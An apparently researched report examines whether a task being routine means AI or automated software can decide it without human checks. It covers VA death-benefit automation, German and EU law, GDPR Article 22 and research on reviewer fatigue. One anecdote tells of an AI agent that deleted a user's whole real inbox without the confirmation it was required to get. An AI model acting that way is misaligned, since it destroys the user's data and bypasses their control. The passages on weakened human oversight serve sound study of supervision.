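# Is task routineness a reliable signal that AI can run unsupervised?

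## What "routine" and "unsupervised" mean

Many organisations let artificial intelligence (AI) and older kinds of software settle claims, renew benefits or remove posts without a person looking at each case. They often choose routine work for this because they assume it carries little risk. The question is whether a task's routineness is a reliable signal that a machine can do it unsupervised. After a veteran died of heart disease in 2023, the family applied to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for death benefits, and an automated system approved payments of $22,692 two days later. The military news site Task & Purpose (2026) reported that an inspector general's review found the approval wrong.

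Much larger companies make the same assumption in a more qualified form. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would rely less on outside contractors for content moderation and more on AI. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted Meta as saying that AI can take on work "better-suited to technology", such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. Meta's other example, areas where drug sellers and scammers constantly change their tactics, is far from repetitive. Meta also said, according to Social Media Today, that it would expand its use of AI only once the new systems consistently outperformed current methods. Repetition is one of Meta's reasons, but probably not the decisive one.

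### Four properties under one word

In everyday use, "routine" covers at least four things: the task comes up often, someone can write down the rules for doing it, the inputs look much alike, and little is at stake in any single case. Fresno State's *Programmed Decisions*, a teaching note for management students, combines them. It describes programmed decisions as arising daily, being repetitive and structured, following predetermined rules and having "a low scope of impact". A textbook chapter, OpenStax's *What is the difference between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions?*, defines these decisions more carefully, by repetition and known criteria, and includes some that are fairly complex.

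A task can have some of the four properties without the others. Hospital staff match the donor's blood type to the patient's before transfusions many times a day, using a rule that fits in a small table and inputs that take only a few values, but a mistake can kill. The US government divides the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by a fixed formula, but it does so only once every ten years, and the result determines each state's representation for a decade. A clerk who reimburses travel expenses works every day from a short written policy and rarely handles a large sum, but the receipts include taxi slips, hotel bills and phone photographs in any language. Reading the handwritten amount on a cheque was for decades a frequent, minor chore in banks, but nobody could write down the rules for it.

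Confusing these properties has practical consequences. The trade magazine Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) describes a division of labour in insurance in which AI agents resolve low-complexity claims end to end while managers keep control of "complex, high-impact scenarios". This division does not account for complex claims over small sums or simple claims on which a family's housing depends. An insurer that sorts by complexity alone would send the second kind to the AI agents.

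### Where the definitions come from

In 1960, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, distinguished programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. By then, according to the historian Thomas Haigh, large American firms had begun to use computers for their most routine administrative processes. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) quotes Simon's definitions. Decisions are programmed "to the extent that" they are repetitive and routine and the organisation has a definite procedure for them, so that nobody has to treat each one as new. They are nonprogrammed to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential". Simon saw the two types as ends of a continuum.

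The word "consequential" made stakes part of Simon's definition from the beginning. One reason he gives for an organisation having no standard method for a problem is that the problem may be so important that it deserves individual treatment. Anyone who applies the definition faithfully therefore has to judge the stakes before calling a decision programmed. A manager who infers that little is at stake because a task is repetitive and has a procedure has skipped that judgement.

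Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", and they used Simon's three phases of decision-making: noticing that a decision is needed, working out the possible responses, and choosing one. A problem is fully structured only if there are rules for all three. Their example is reordering stock when demand is well known and delivery times are predictable. When the stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order, and no judgement is needed. Many office tasks have good rules for choosing a response but poor ones for noticing that a decision is needed. A benefits manual may have an exact rule for what a widow receives when she presents a marriage certificate, but no rule for detecting that a later divorce ended that marriage.

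In 1967 the sociologist Charles Perrow classified organisations' work by how many exceptions come up and whether people can work out how to respond to them through logical analysis. These two dimensions vary independently. Perrow called work "routine" if it has few exceptions and analysis can resolve them, "engineering" if it has many exceptions that analysis can still resolve, and "craft" if it has few exceptions but only experience can resolve them. Craft work is difficult to judge when deciding what to automate, because it is hard to tell from routine work until an exception comes up that no procedure covers, which may take a long time.

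Labour economists have mostly used a later definition. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. They wanted to explain why demand for college-educated workers had grown, and they traced how computers replaced people in routine tasks between 1960 and 1998 while making people who solve problems more productive. For that purpose, it hardly matters what happens when the machine gets a case wrong, and the definition doesn't address that or whether anyone should watch the machine.

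The boundary has also moved since 2003. Autor and colleagues classed driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine, and they set pattern-recognising software aside in a footnote because it had played little part in the period they studied. Trained systems now do both tasks. Under the old definition, one could argue that a machine is trustworthy on routine work because someone has spelled out what it will do in every contingency. That argument is weaker now because nobody has done this for a system that learned from examples.

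Autor and colleagues also repeat Simon's observation that controlling the surroundings can substitute for flexibility. A factory robot doesn't need vision if every part arrives in the same position. Offices do something similar with forms. If an agency makes applicants choose from six household types, the form will make their applications very uniform, though their lives may be as varied as ever. Someone whose household fits none of the six picks the closest one, and the case then looks ordinary.

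In this report, a routine task is one that people or machines do often, by rules that someone can write down, on inputs that mostly look alike. The definition leaves out stakes because including low stakes would make the claim that routine tasks are safe to leave unsupervised partly true by definition.

### Errors and their size

The word "mostly" in that definition leaves room for edge cases. An edge case is a rare input that the usual rule or learned pattern handles badly, such as a claimant with two legal surnames or a death certificate from abroad. Distribution shift is a separate problem that occurs when the inputs, rules or surroundings change after testing, so the old test results no longer describe the system. A new form or a change in the law can make a once-rare case common.

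The error rate is the share of cases that a system decides wrongly. Severity is how bad a given error is for the people it affects, and one can be high while the other is low. The VA Office of Inspector General (2025), the department's internal watchdog, examined a sample of 150 automated claims for burial benefits and estimated that 83% of some 12,500 such claims contained an error. About 16% of the claims were underpaid, by roughly $1.9 million in total, or some $950 each. Either percentage could be called the error rate, depending on what counts as an error, but neither measures how much a $950 underpayment harms a family that has just paid for a funeral.

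### Degrees of supervision

A system runs unsupervised when its output takes effect before a person has checked it. Several arrangements fall between full checking and none, and they differ mainly in when someone can discover an error.

| Arrangement | What people check | When an error can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Every case first | Every output, before it takes effect | Before it does harm |
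| Doubtful cases first | Outputs that the system or a rule flags | Before harm in flagged cases, later or never in the rest |
| Samples afterwards | A random draw of finished cases | After the decision has taken effect |
| Complaints only | Cases that somebody disputes | After the affected person notices and objects |
| Nothing | No cases | By accident |

A workload is fully supervised only if someone checks every case before it goes through. If staff check only the cases flagged as doubtful, the rest run unsupervised, and the arrangement depends on how well the doubtful cases are flagged. In the burial claims, for example, one of the most common errors that the VA Office of Inspector General identified was that the system denied claims for transportation costs that it should have passed to a claims processor. An audit sample, in which an auditor fully checks finished cases drawn at random,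 gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but leaves most individual errors uncorrected. Complaints reveal a biased selection of errors, since few people report being overpaid.

End-to-end automation means that a case goes from intake to final decision and notice with no human involvement. People may still audit samples afterwards to monitor the system's overall performance. Industry guidance tends to blur the distinction between automation with and without such audits. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Agentic AI Transforms Insurance Claims in 2026* advises insurers to separate decisions that a system can fully automate, decisions that need human review before execution, and decisions on which AI should only make a recommendation. In the last two categories, a person reviews or makes the decision before it reaches the customer. Everything else counts as full automation, whether or not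 the insurer audits it.

"Autonomy", a word common in research on AI agents, usually refers to ability. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of task that it can finish without help at an acceptable success rate. In symbols,

Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H },

where k is a level of complexity, SR(k) is the share of tasks at that level that the agent completes, and H is a threshold that the user picks, for instance 80%. Wang and colleagues measure complexity by counting the steps in a task, which is a different thing from routineness. A payroll run has many steps and is nearly the same every month, while judging whether a joke is a threat may take one step and be new each time. Their score also records each attempt as a success or a failure, so a harmless slip weighs as much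 as a ruinous one. An organisation could learn from such a measure what an agent is able to do alone, and would still have to decide what to let it do alone.

### What a reliable signal would be

For an organisation making that decision, a signal is reliable if few of the tasks marked safe because of it cause harm when nobody checks them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency marks 150 tasks as safe because they are routine. If 3 of them would do serious harm when left unchecked, the mark is wrong for 2% of them. If 30 would, it is wrong for 20%.

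Routineness is a reliable signal only if few routine tasks are harmful when left unchecked. It isn't enough that most harmful tasks are nonroutine. Suppose 40 of the agency's 50 nonroutine tasks and 30 of its 150 routine ones would be harmful if left unchecked. Most of the 70 harmful tasks are then nonroutine, but one in five of the routine tasks, which the signal marks as safe, is still harmful. How few is few enough depends on severity, since a single harmful task among 150 may be too many if it can make people lose their homes. People must also be able to tell in advance whether a task is routine, because recognising it as unusual after it has gone wrong is too late to prevent the harm.

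### Three kinds of system

Three broad kinds of system do this work, though real products often combine them. In a fixed-rule system, programmers turn written rules into code, and the same input always produces the same output. The VA's death-benefit system works this way once it has extracted the data from scanned documents. A trained classifier, such as a spam filter, learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, usually with a score that operators can use to flag doubtful cases. Nobody writes its rule, and it will assign a category even to an input unlike anything in its training. A language-model agent is built on a model trained on large amounts of text. It takes instructions in ordinary language, can use other software, and may carry out many steps before it finishes. Meta has used both trained kinds. It has used AI to detect spam and abuse for years, and Bloomberg's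 *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that it recently began testing tools built on large language models.

Many of the best documented incidents involve systems that follow fixed rules, which most people would hesitate to call AI. Some of their lessons still apply to AI because they concern how an organisation oversees its systems. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that quality checks on automated decisions were weaker than those on human decisions. With weaker checks, errors will go undetected whatever technology produced them. The danger of a shared defect, one fault that produces the same error in every case it touches, also partly applies to AI. For example, a classifier trained on too few foreign certificates may misread them for every applicant who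 sends one.

Other lessons may not transfer. A defect in a fixed rule recurs exactly, so one well-chosen test case can expose it and one correction can remove it. A language-model agent may handle the same case correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and a change that fixes one fault can introduce another, so a single successful test is much weaker evidence. It is less clear whether lessons about edge cases transfer. An agent may cope sensibly with a situation that no programmer foresaw, where a fixed rule would fail, so the old incidents could make AI look worse at edge cases than it is. But a fixed-rule system can also stop and hand over a case that meets none of its conditions, while an agent may produce a plausible answer that nobody has a reason to check.

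### A running example

As a hypothetical example, an agency renews 1,000,000 payments a year with an automated system. The task is routine because it recurs constantly, the eligibility rules are written down, and most files look alike. Of the renewals, 98% are ordinary, and the system decides 0.1% of these wrongly. The remaining 2% are unusual, perhaps because the recipient has moved abroad or the household has split, and the system decides 20% of these wrongly.

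## The case for letting AI run routine tasks alone

In the agency example, about 980,000 of the year's 1,000,000 renewals are ordinary, and the system decides all but 980 of those correctly. People can accept that it makes mistakes and still support letting it run alone on those files, as long as they believe that a person checking every file would add little or would cost more than the checking is worth.

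### Why checking may add little

When a written rule settles the outcome, two competent clerks with the same facts should reach the same decision. Suppose a family receives a fixed monthly sum for each child under 16 who lives in the country. Once the agency knows the child's age and address, the clerk has no judgment left to make. Software will also apply the rule the same way to every family, while clerks with different habits may not. This argument covers only applying the rule. Someone or something still has to establish the child's age and address.

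Frequent tasks are also easier to test. If a system's true error rate were 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 cases would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of containing no errors. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The agency processes 3,000 renewals in little more than a day, while an office with 50 cases a year would need 60 years to collect that many. The result should also hold for next month's files if they resemble this month's, which is more likely when the inputs are uniform.

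People make mistakes on dull work. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Checking a machine that is right 999 times in 1,000 is fairly similar to this task, though deciding the files oneself is different, since every file calls for some action.

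The system makes 980 errors a year on the ordinary files. The clerks would make 9,800 if they decided 1% of those files wrongly, but only 490 if they decided 0.05% wrongly. An agency can't tell whether the system is more accurate than its clerks unless it has audited both by the same standard.

A reviewer can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. Let e be the share of cases that the system decides wrongly, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

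c × e > w × (1 − e).

On the ordinary files, where e is 0.1%, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors reduces the total only if they spoil fewer than about one correct decision in 2,000 (w below about 0.05%). On the unusual files, where e is 20%, the same reviewer could spoil up to one correct decision in eight before adding more errors than they remove. The same person could therefore reduce errors on the unusual files and increase them on the ordinary ones. The inequality counts all errors equally, however, so it doesn't show that review is pointless where a single missed error would be disastrous.

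Checking the ordinary renewals would also take about 82,000 hours a year at five minutes a file, the work of some 50 full-time clerks. If those clerks moved to the 20,000 unusual files, each file would get about four more hours of attention. In their survey of German law on automated decisions, *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) say one benefit of the technology is that civil servants can concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need judgement and empathy. Checks can also delay renewals, and a recipient who waits three weeks may miss a rent payment even if the check finds nothing wrong.

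Letting the system decide ordinary files alone can free clerks to work on unusual ones. This is probably the best argument for letting it run alone, because it holds even if clerks are as accurate as the machine. The argument depends on two things that routineness doesn't guarantee. The agency must be able to tell unusual files from ordinary ones before deciding them, and it must move the clerks to the unusual files instead of cutting their jobs.

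### Governments that already do this

Several governments have decided simple cases automatically for years. By about 2020, Norway was using software to make most tax decisions about individuals and to decide more than 70% of applications to the state educational loan fund. Nav, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, decides some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit, retirement pensions and parental benefit without a person. The software determines whether to grant the application and to what extent.

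The best evidence on results comes from Sweden. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined parental benefit, annual income tax for private individuals and learner driver's permits. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more effective and efficient. It also found that automation had, in most cases, increased legal certainty, which roughly means that decisions follow the law predictably. These are large programmes that affect much of the population, so the findings are stronger evidence than a pilot project or a vendor's case study would be.

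The same audit describes the agencies' control and follow-up as inadequate, and warns that errors can have major consequences for individuals. This weakens the case somewhat, because an agency can measure savings in time and money without checking individual decisions, but it can't know how many are wrong unless it follows them up. The Swedish results are better evidence that automating routine decisions saves money than that those decisions need no supervision.

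Some failures would escape even a good audit of finished cases. In *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, Larsson and Haldar (2021) study Norway's child benefit system, which uses national data to deliver the benefit proactively, and discuss the concern that such systems make welfare less accessible to some people. If a family's details are missing from the data, the system may never open a case for them. An audit of finished cases would then miss the family, and the measured error rate would not change. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, expects digital benefit systems to be more efficient but also warns that they can reduce access for digitally excluded people.

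It is also unclear how far this experience extends to newer kinds of AI. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that German authorities still rely mainly on software that follows fixed rules.

### What people hand over to AI agents

Companies that sell or use AI agents make a similar argument, usually with extra conditions. Databricks has an interest in selling agents, but its customer guide, *How do teams decide which tasks should stay human-led versus agent-led?*, doesn't treat repetition as sufficient. It recommends agents for tasks with clear inputs, repeatable logic and minor consequences for errors, and tells customers to consider whether they can easily correct a wrong output and measure quality. For tasks with little ambiguity but serious consequences, it recommends that a person approve the agent's work. The agency's renewals would probably fall into that group, since many recipients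 depend on the money.

An internal entry on the World Health Organization's AI portal (Pujari, 2026) has a simpler rule. It lets staff automate repetitive tasks, such as data entry or invoice processing, but not tasks "that require human judgment or oversight". To apply this rule, staff must already know whether a task requires oversight, which is what they would want to find out. Paying invoices is repetitive, but an invoice with new bank details may be a fraud, and someone should probably telephone the supplier before paying it. This invoice seems to require oversight, even though the entry lists invoice processing as a task that staff may automate.

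Practitioners' accounts suggest that people who delegate to agents consider the consequences of mistakes at least as much as how repetitive a task is. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Fortune that agents work best when a task is low-risk and loosely defined, and mistakes matter little (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). A loosely defined task is close to the opposite of a routine one. Shoham's example is an agent that reads 10,000 websites overnight and picks out interesting items, where a poor choice wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe would let an agent scan LinkedIn messages or track the news overnight, but was doubtful about letting it answer customer feedback. Greenstein had also let an agent arrange a dry-cleaning pickup from start to finish, which took several emails and a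 look through the doorbell camera.

Others divide the work by how much checking each part needs. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that some tasks can go entirely to an agent, some need a quick review and some should stay with people. One client wanted to automate all communication with investors. The AI drafted the emails well but couldn't detect when a funder was losing interest, so a person still had to decide whether to send them. These accounts come from a few people who work with agents, so they don't show how common any of these practices is.

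One of Goldman's cases is relevant to the argument from testing. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had an agent manage a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she gave it access to her real inbox, it lost the original instruction and deleted everything without asking for the required confirmation. Sorting email is about as routine as office work gets, and the two inboxes presumably seemed similar enough to make the trial worthwhile. Experiments on agents' reliability are better evidence than one anecdote, but this case shows that inputs can look alike to a person and still differ in a way that affects the system.

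### Discretion in German law

Germany has written a version of the argument into its general law on administrative procedure. Section 35a, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a fee notice, entirely automatically if a legal provision allows this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

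An authority has discretion when it may choose among several lawful outcomes, for example when it "may" waive a fee. It has a margin of appreciation when the law leaves it room to judge whether a condition is met, as when examiners mark an essay. Courts review that judgement only to a limited extent. Where neither exists, the facts and the law should determine a single correct result. Requiring the absence of both makes it a legal condition that the written rules leave little to judge.

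A task can be routine and still fail this condition. An office might decide thousands of fee-waiver requests a year, all on the same form, but section 35a would not let it automate those decisions if officials had discretion in each case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that an automated decision that required discretion would be unlawful and potentially void. They consider cases borderline when internal rules already fix how officials use their discretion. An authority could then make its decisions easier to automate by writing such rules, without making the applicants' circumstances any simpler.

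The condition can also let difficult decisions through. Courts can fully review how an authority applies some legal terms, such as "prevailing public interest", so the authority has no margin of appreciation. Officially there is one right answer, but finding it takes legal reasoning that scholars cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider beyond the ability of algorithms. Requiring a separate legal provision helps because the legislature then chooses the suitable procedures, instead of the office that wants to save time. Germany has used section 35a sparingly since introducing it in 2017. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration as the few practical examples so far.

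Tax and social welfare have their own procedural codes, whose looser wording permits full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that tax law suits automation because it involves so many routine measures, whereas police law may severely affect people's freedoms and needs attention to each situation. Repetition counts in favour of automation here, but some tax cases still reach an official. Risk-management software can flag a case, a random check can select it, or the taxpayer can request an official's review in a special section of the return. The taxpayer's request is particularly useful because the taxpayer may know about an unusual circumstance that no software could detect from the figures.

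Bavaria's 2022 digital law goes further, with none of the restrictions in section 35a. Authorities must instead check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and offer people advice and hearings in non-digital form. Bavaria thus relies less on choosing the right tasks in advance and more on monitoring the system once it is running.

### Narrow tasks in the EU's AI Act

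The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and essential public benefits. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the company that developed the system, take a system out of this class if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The first, point (a), is that the system is intended for a "narrow procedural task". The others cover systems that improve the result of finished human work, detect deviations from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment.

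The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of narrow procedural tasks. A system may sort school applications by the grade applied for, convert scanned visa documents into text or mark exact duplicates, but it may not score or rank the documents, or label them "useful" and "less useful" for the official who will decide. Both kinds of task might happen thousands of times a day on identical forms, but the Commission separates them by their influence on the decision.

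Two of its examples about chatbots show this. In both, a case handler deciding on someone's benefits asks a chatbot questions. If the chatbot only supplies existing facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, and the case handler reviews them, the system can be exempt. If it answers legal questions about that applicant's eligibility, it is high-risk, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision. The European Commission adds that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to be involved.

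A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting from applicants' records how likely each one is to commit fraud is profiling, but grouping them by age may not be. Scoring a million files by exactly the same steps would not change the system's legal class.

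Providers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept these duties but called for simpler registration. The amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add three paragraphs to Article 6, mostly about safety components in products, and do not reword Article 6(3). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk rules for Annex III, which were originally due in August 2026.

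The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Even a correctly exempted system can do harm. According to the draft, software that flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant could count as performing a narrow procedural task. If it wrongly flags a complete application for income support, the household may wait weeks for money. The European Commission acknowledges that some risks may remain when a system meets one of the conditions, and says that there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. So a system's function is also a proxy for how much harm it can do, though probably a better one than repetition.

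### A narrower claim than "routine is safe"

Section 35a depends on whether officials have a choice to make, and Article 6(3)(a) depends on a system's role in a decision. Neither requires the task to be repetitive. Governments want to automate high-volume procedures because software is rarely worth building for infrequent decisions, but high volume doesn't show that a procedure can run without supervision.

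The two rules also support different kinds of automation. Section 35a can cover an entire decision. The EU exemption mostly covers steps that come before or alongside a decision, and in several of the Commission's examples a case handler must review the output. The exemption is not evidence that AI can safely decide simple cases alone, because a system that makes the decision has the greatest possible influence over it.

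A decision that involves no discretion can still rest on wrong facts, as the example of the widow and the undetected divorce showed. German law partly addresses this by requiring an authority that uses automated procedures to consider relevant facts that a party provides and that the procedure would not have found. This helps people who know which facts matter and report them, but it does little about an overpayment that the recipient has no reason to report.

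The evidence therefore supports letting a system decide without a check on each case when a rule fixes the outcome, the system can establish the facts, and unusual cases reliably reach an official. Many routine tasks meet these conditions, but many don't. A German legislature might accept the agency's automated renewals if the eligibility rules leave no discretion. Under the AI Act, the renewals would be high-risk however simple the files were, because the system decides whether people receive essential benefits. The European Commission points out that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system, so software too simple to count as AI would avoid this classification even though recipients would depend on the payments just as much.

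## Two rival views: keep people on the work, or judge by consequences

Some people would reject even this narrower claim. One group wants people to keep doing routine work, partly to stay in practice and partly so that anyone with an unusual case can talk to a person. Another group would accept automating much of it, but would choose the tasks based on the consequences of an error and give little weight to whether they are routine.

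### Practice on the easy cases

The argument about practice goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automating the easy parts therefore leaves the hard parts to someone who now gets less practice.

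Bainbridge gave several reasons why taking over is difficult. Manual skills fade without use, and knowledge is harder to recall when people rarely use it. People also learn what works by trying things and seeing the result, which someone who only watches can't do. An operator who has been watching a screen needs time to work out what state the plant is in, which someone running it by hand would already know. People also can't watch well for long when little happens, as Mackworth's experiments showed. The first operators of an automated plant had learned the job by hand, but their successors would not have. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never have to step in.

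Bainbridge's argument is weaker for an office than for a plant. A clerk who receives a strange file can take an afternoon to look up the rules without causing an accident. If the agency in the running example moves its clerks to the 20,000 unusual renewals, they will also get plenty of practice on difficult cases. The argument applies better to a team that sees ten exceptions a year, and to recruits who have never decided an ordinary file and so may not notice when one is odd. How much skill people lose needs to be measured, and it probably differs between jobs.

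### Someone to hear the unusual case

The other argument for keeping people on the work is fairness to whoever receives the decision. Due process in American law requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property, and courts treat benefits promised by statute as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments without first letting them state their case orally to an impartial official. Written statements weren't enough, partly because many recipients could not write well enough to explain their situation. A form with six household types creates much the same problem for a family that fits none of them.

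Under this argument, someone must be available to hear unusual cases and have the authority to change the result. People must also learn enough about a decision to see when something is wrong with it. Nobody needs to decide every ordinary case, because most of the agency's 980,000 ordinary recipients have nothing to tell an official.

The U.S. Congress went further in the PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to veterans who had been near burn pits and other toxic hazards. Congress expected many new claims, so it told VA to write a five-year plan for modernising its benefits systems and describe how the plan would incorporate nine principles. Under these principles, automation should make decisions faster and more accurate, but it "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation". Employees should continue to decide whether to approve claims, with no exception for simple ones. Automation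 also should not weaken claimants' due process rights or reduce the workforce.

The House of Representatives listed nearly the same nine principles in an earlier bill, the *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, and recommended that VA increase automation in accordance with them, so the principles did not come from hostility to automation. In its summary of that bill, *VA Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs blamed "inefficient, outdated, and dysfunctional" computer systems for keeping veterans from benefits they had earned. Congress seems to have wanted software that makes employees faster without replacing their judgement. In testimony the following year, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2023) likewise called "embracing automated decision support tools" a key principle of the section.

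By then VA was already deciding some claims without any employee involved. It had granted one category of death benefit end to end since 2014, and it later automated others. A week before the PACT Act became law, VA's lawyers advised that the principles were aspirational, because Congress had written "should" and not "must", and that VA only had to describe how it intended to incorporate them. That is a plausible reading of the text, but it still required a description, and the VA Office of Inspector General found that VA had not told Congress about the end-to-end grants in either its 2023 plan or the 2024 supplement.

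VA's system grants a death-benefit claim if it meets every rule and otherwise sends it to a claims processor, so the claimants who most need a person get one. The system is weaker at explaining its decisions to successful claimants. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that in at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated grants in one year, the decision or the letter did not document the evidence as the law requires. At least 7,000 lacked "favorable findings", which are facts settled in the claimant's favour that bind later officials. Yet the evidence supported most of the grants, and an estimated 2% or more of the decisions led to improper payments. Someone who counts wrong payments would therefore object to a small share of these decisions, while someone who wants claimants to be able to follow and dispute them would object to nearly all.

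Congress may be moving towards more automation. The House has since passed the *Modernizing All Veterans and Survivors Claims Processing Act*, which would require VA to plan wider use of certain automation tools.

### The right to a human decision in Europe

European law looks first at a decision's effect, and its remedy is to involve a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The right applies even when such decisions are routine for the company.

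An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. National laws that permit automated tax assessments fall under the last exception. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

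A decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee merely signs what the software produces. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. National regulators have tried to define what a person must contribute. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch guidance of July 2025 requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This is close to the due-process argument, because the unusual fact is often one the software has no field for.

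Britain kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under the new rules, an organisation can fully automate significant decisions without qualifying for one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, get a human to intervene and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion.

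Duckmanton, in *Automated Decision Making*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes this as a risk-based approach with different practices for high-risk and low-risk situations. But the risk here depends largely on the type of data. A council that stops someone's housing support using only income and address data would fall under the lighter rules, even if the tenant could lose their home. The change also moves human involvement from before the decision to after it, so more depends on whether people who receive a wrong decision ask for help.

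### When oversight wears people down

These laws assume that a person who steps in will do some good. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that this is true of AI agents as companies now build them. They apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's user must pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Mitchell and colleagues add that people handle routine decisions mostly by quick, automatic judgement and don't easily switch to slower analysis in the middle of a task. If so, reviewers are least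 likely to think hard about the work that organisations consider routine. Over time, reviewers also do less of the underlying work and lose the knowledge needed to recognise a bad result.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, that approval counts as a success, and later versions may produce more plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

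They don't propose to abandon oversight. Their remedies fall into six groups, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents:

- Strategic friction makes reviewers think before they approve. A clerk might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's.
- Decision design saves attention for the choices that need it, for instance by presenting a batch of related actions for one review.
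- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Managers can also plant known errors, called canaries, and see whether reviewers catch them.
- Training includes regular work without AI, so that reviewers keep their knowledge of the task.
- Scheduling uses breaks, rotation and shorter shifts.
- Role design gives the job to people who know the subject and who don't benefit from approving the output. It also removes output targets that punish careful reading.

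Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these but acknowledge the drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. There is also early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong. The third is that training will align AI systems well enough to make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on people's preferences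 won't help if those people are already poor judges.

The replies are reasonable, but the evidence is a mix of programmers' accounts of their own boredom, research on older automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Reduced connectivity during essay writing doesn't show that someone will become worse at reviewing benefit renewals. The paper is more convincing on the narrower point that adding an approval button does not amount to supervision.

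Its remedies also take up time that the organisation hoped to save. A clerk who has to decide each file before seeing the system's answer saves no time on it. Mitchell and colleagues would reserve some of these extra steps for high-stakes moments and "consequential" actions, so anyone who adopts their proposals must first work out which actions those are.

### Choosing automation by its consequences

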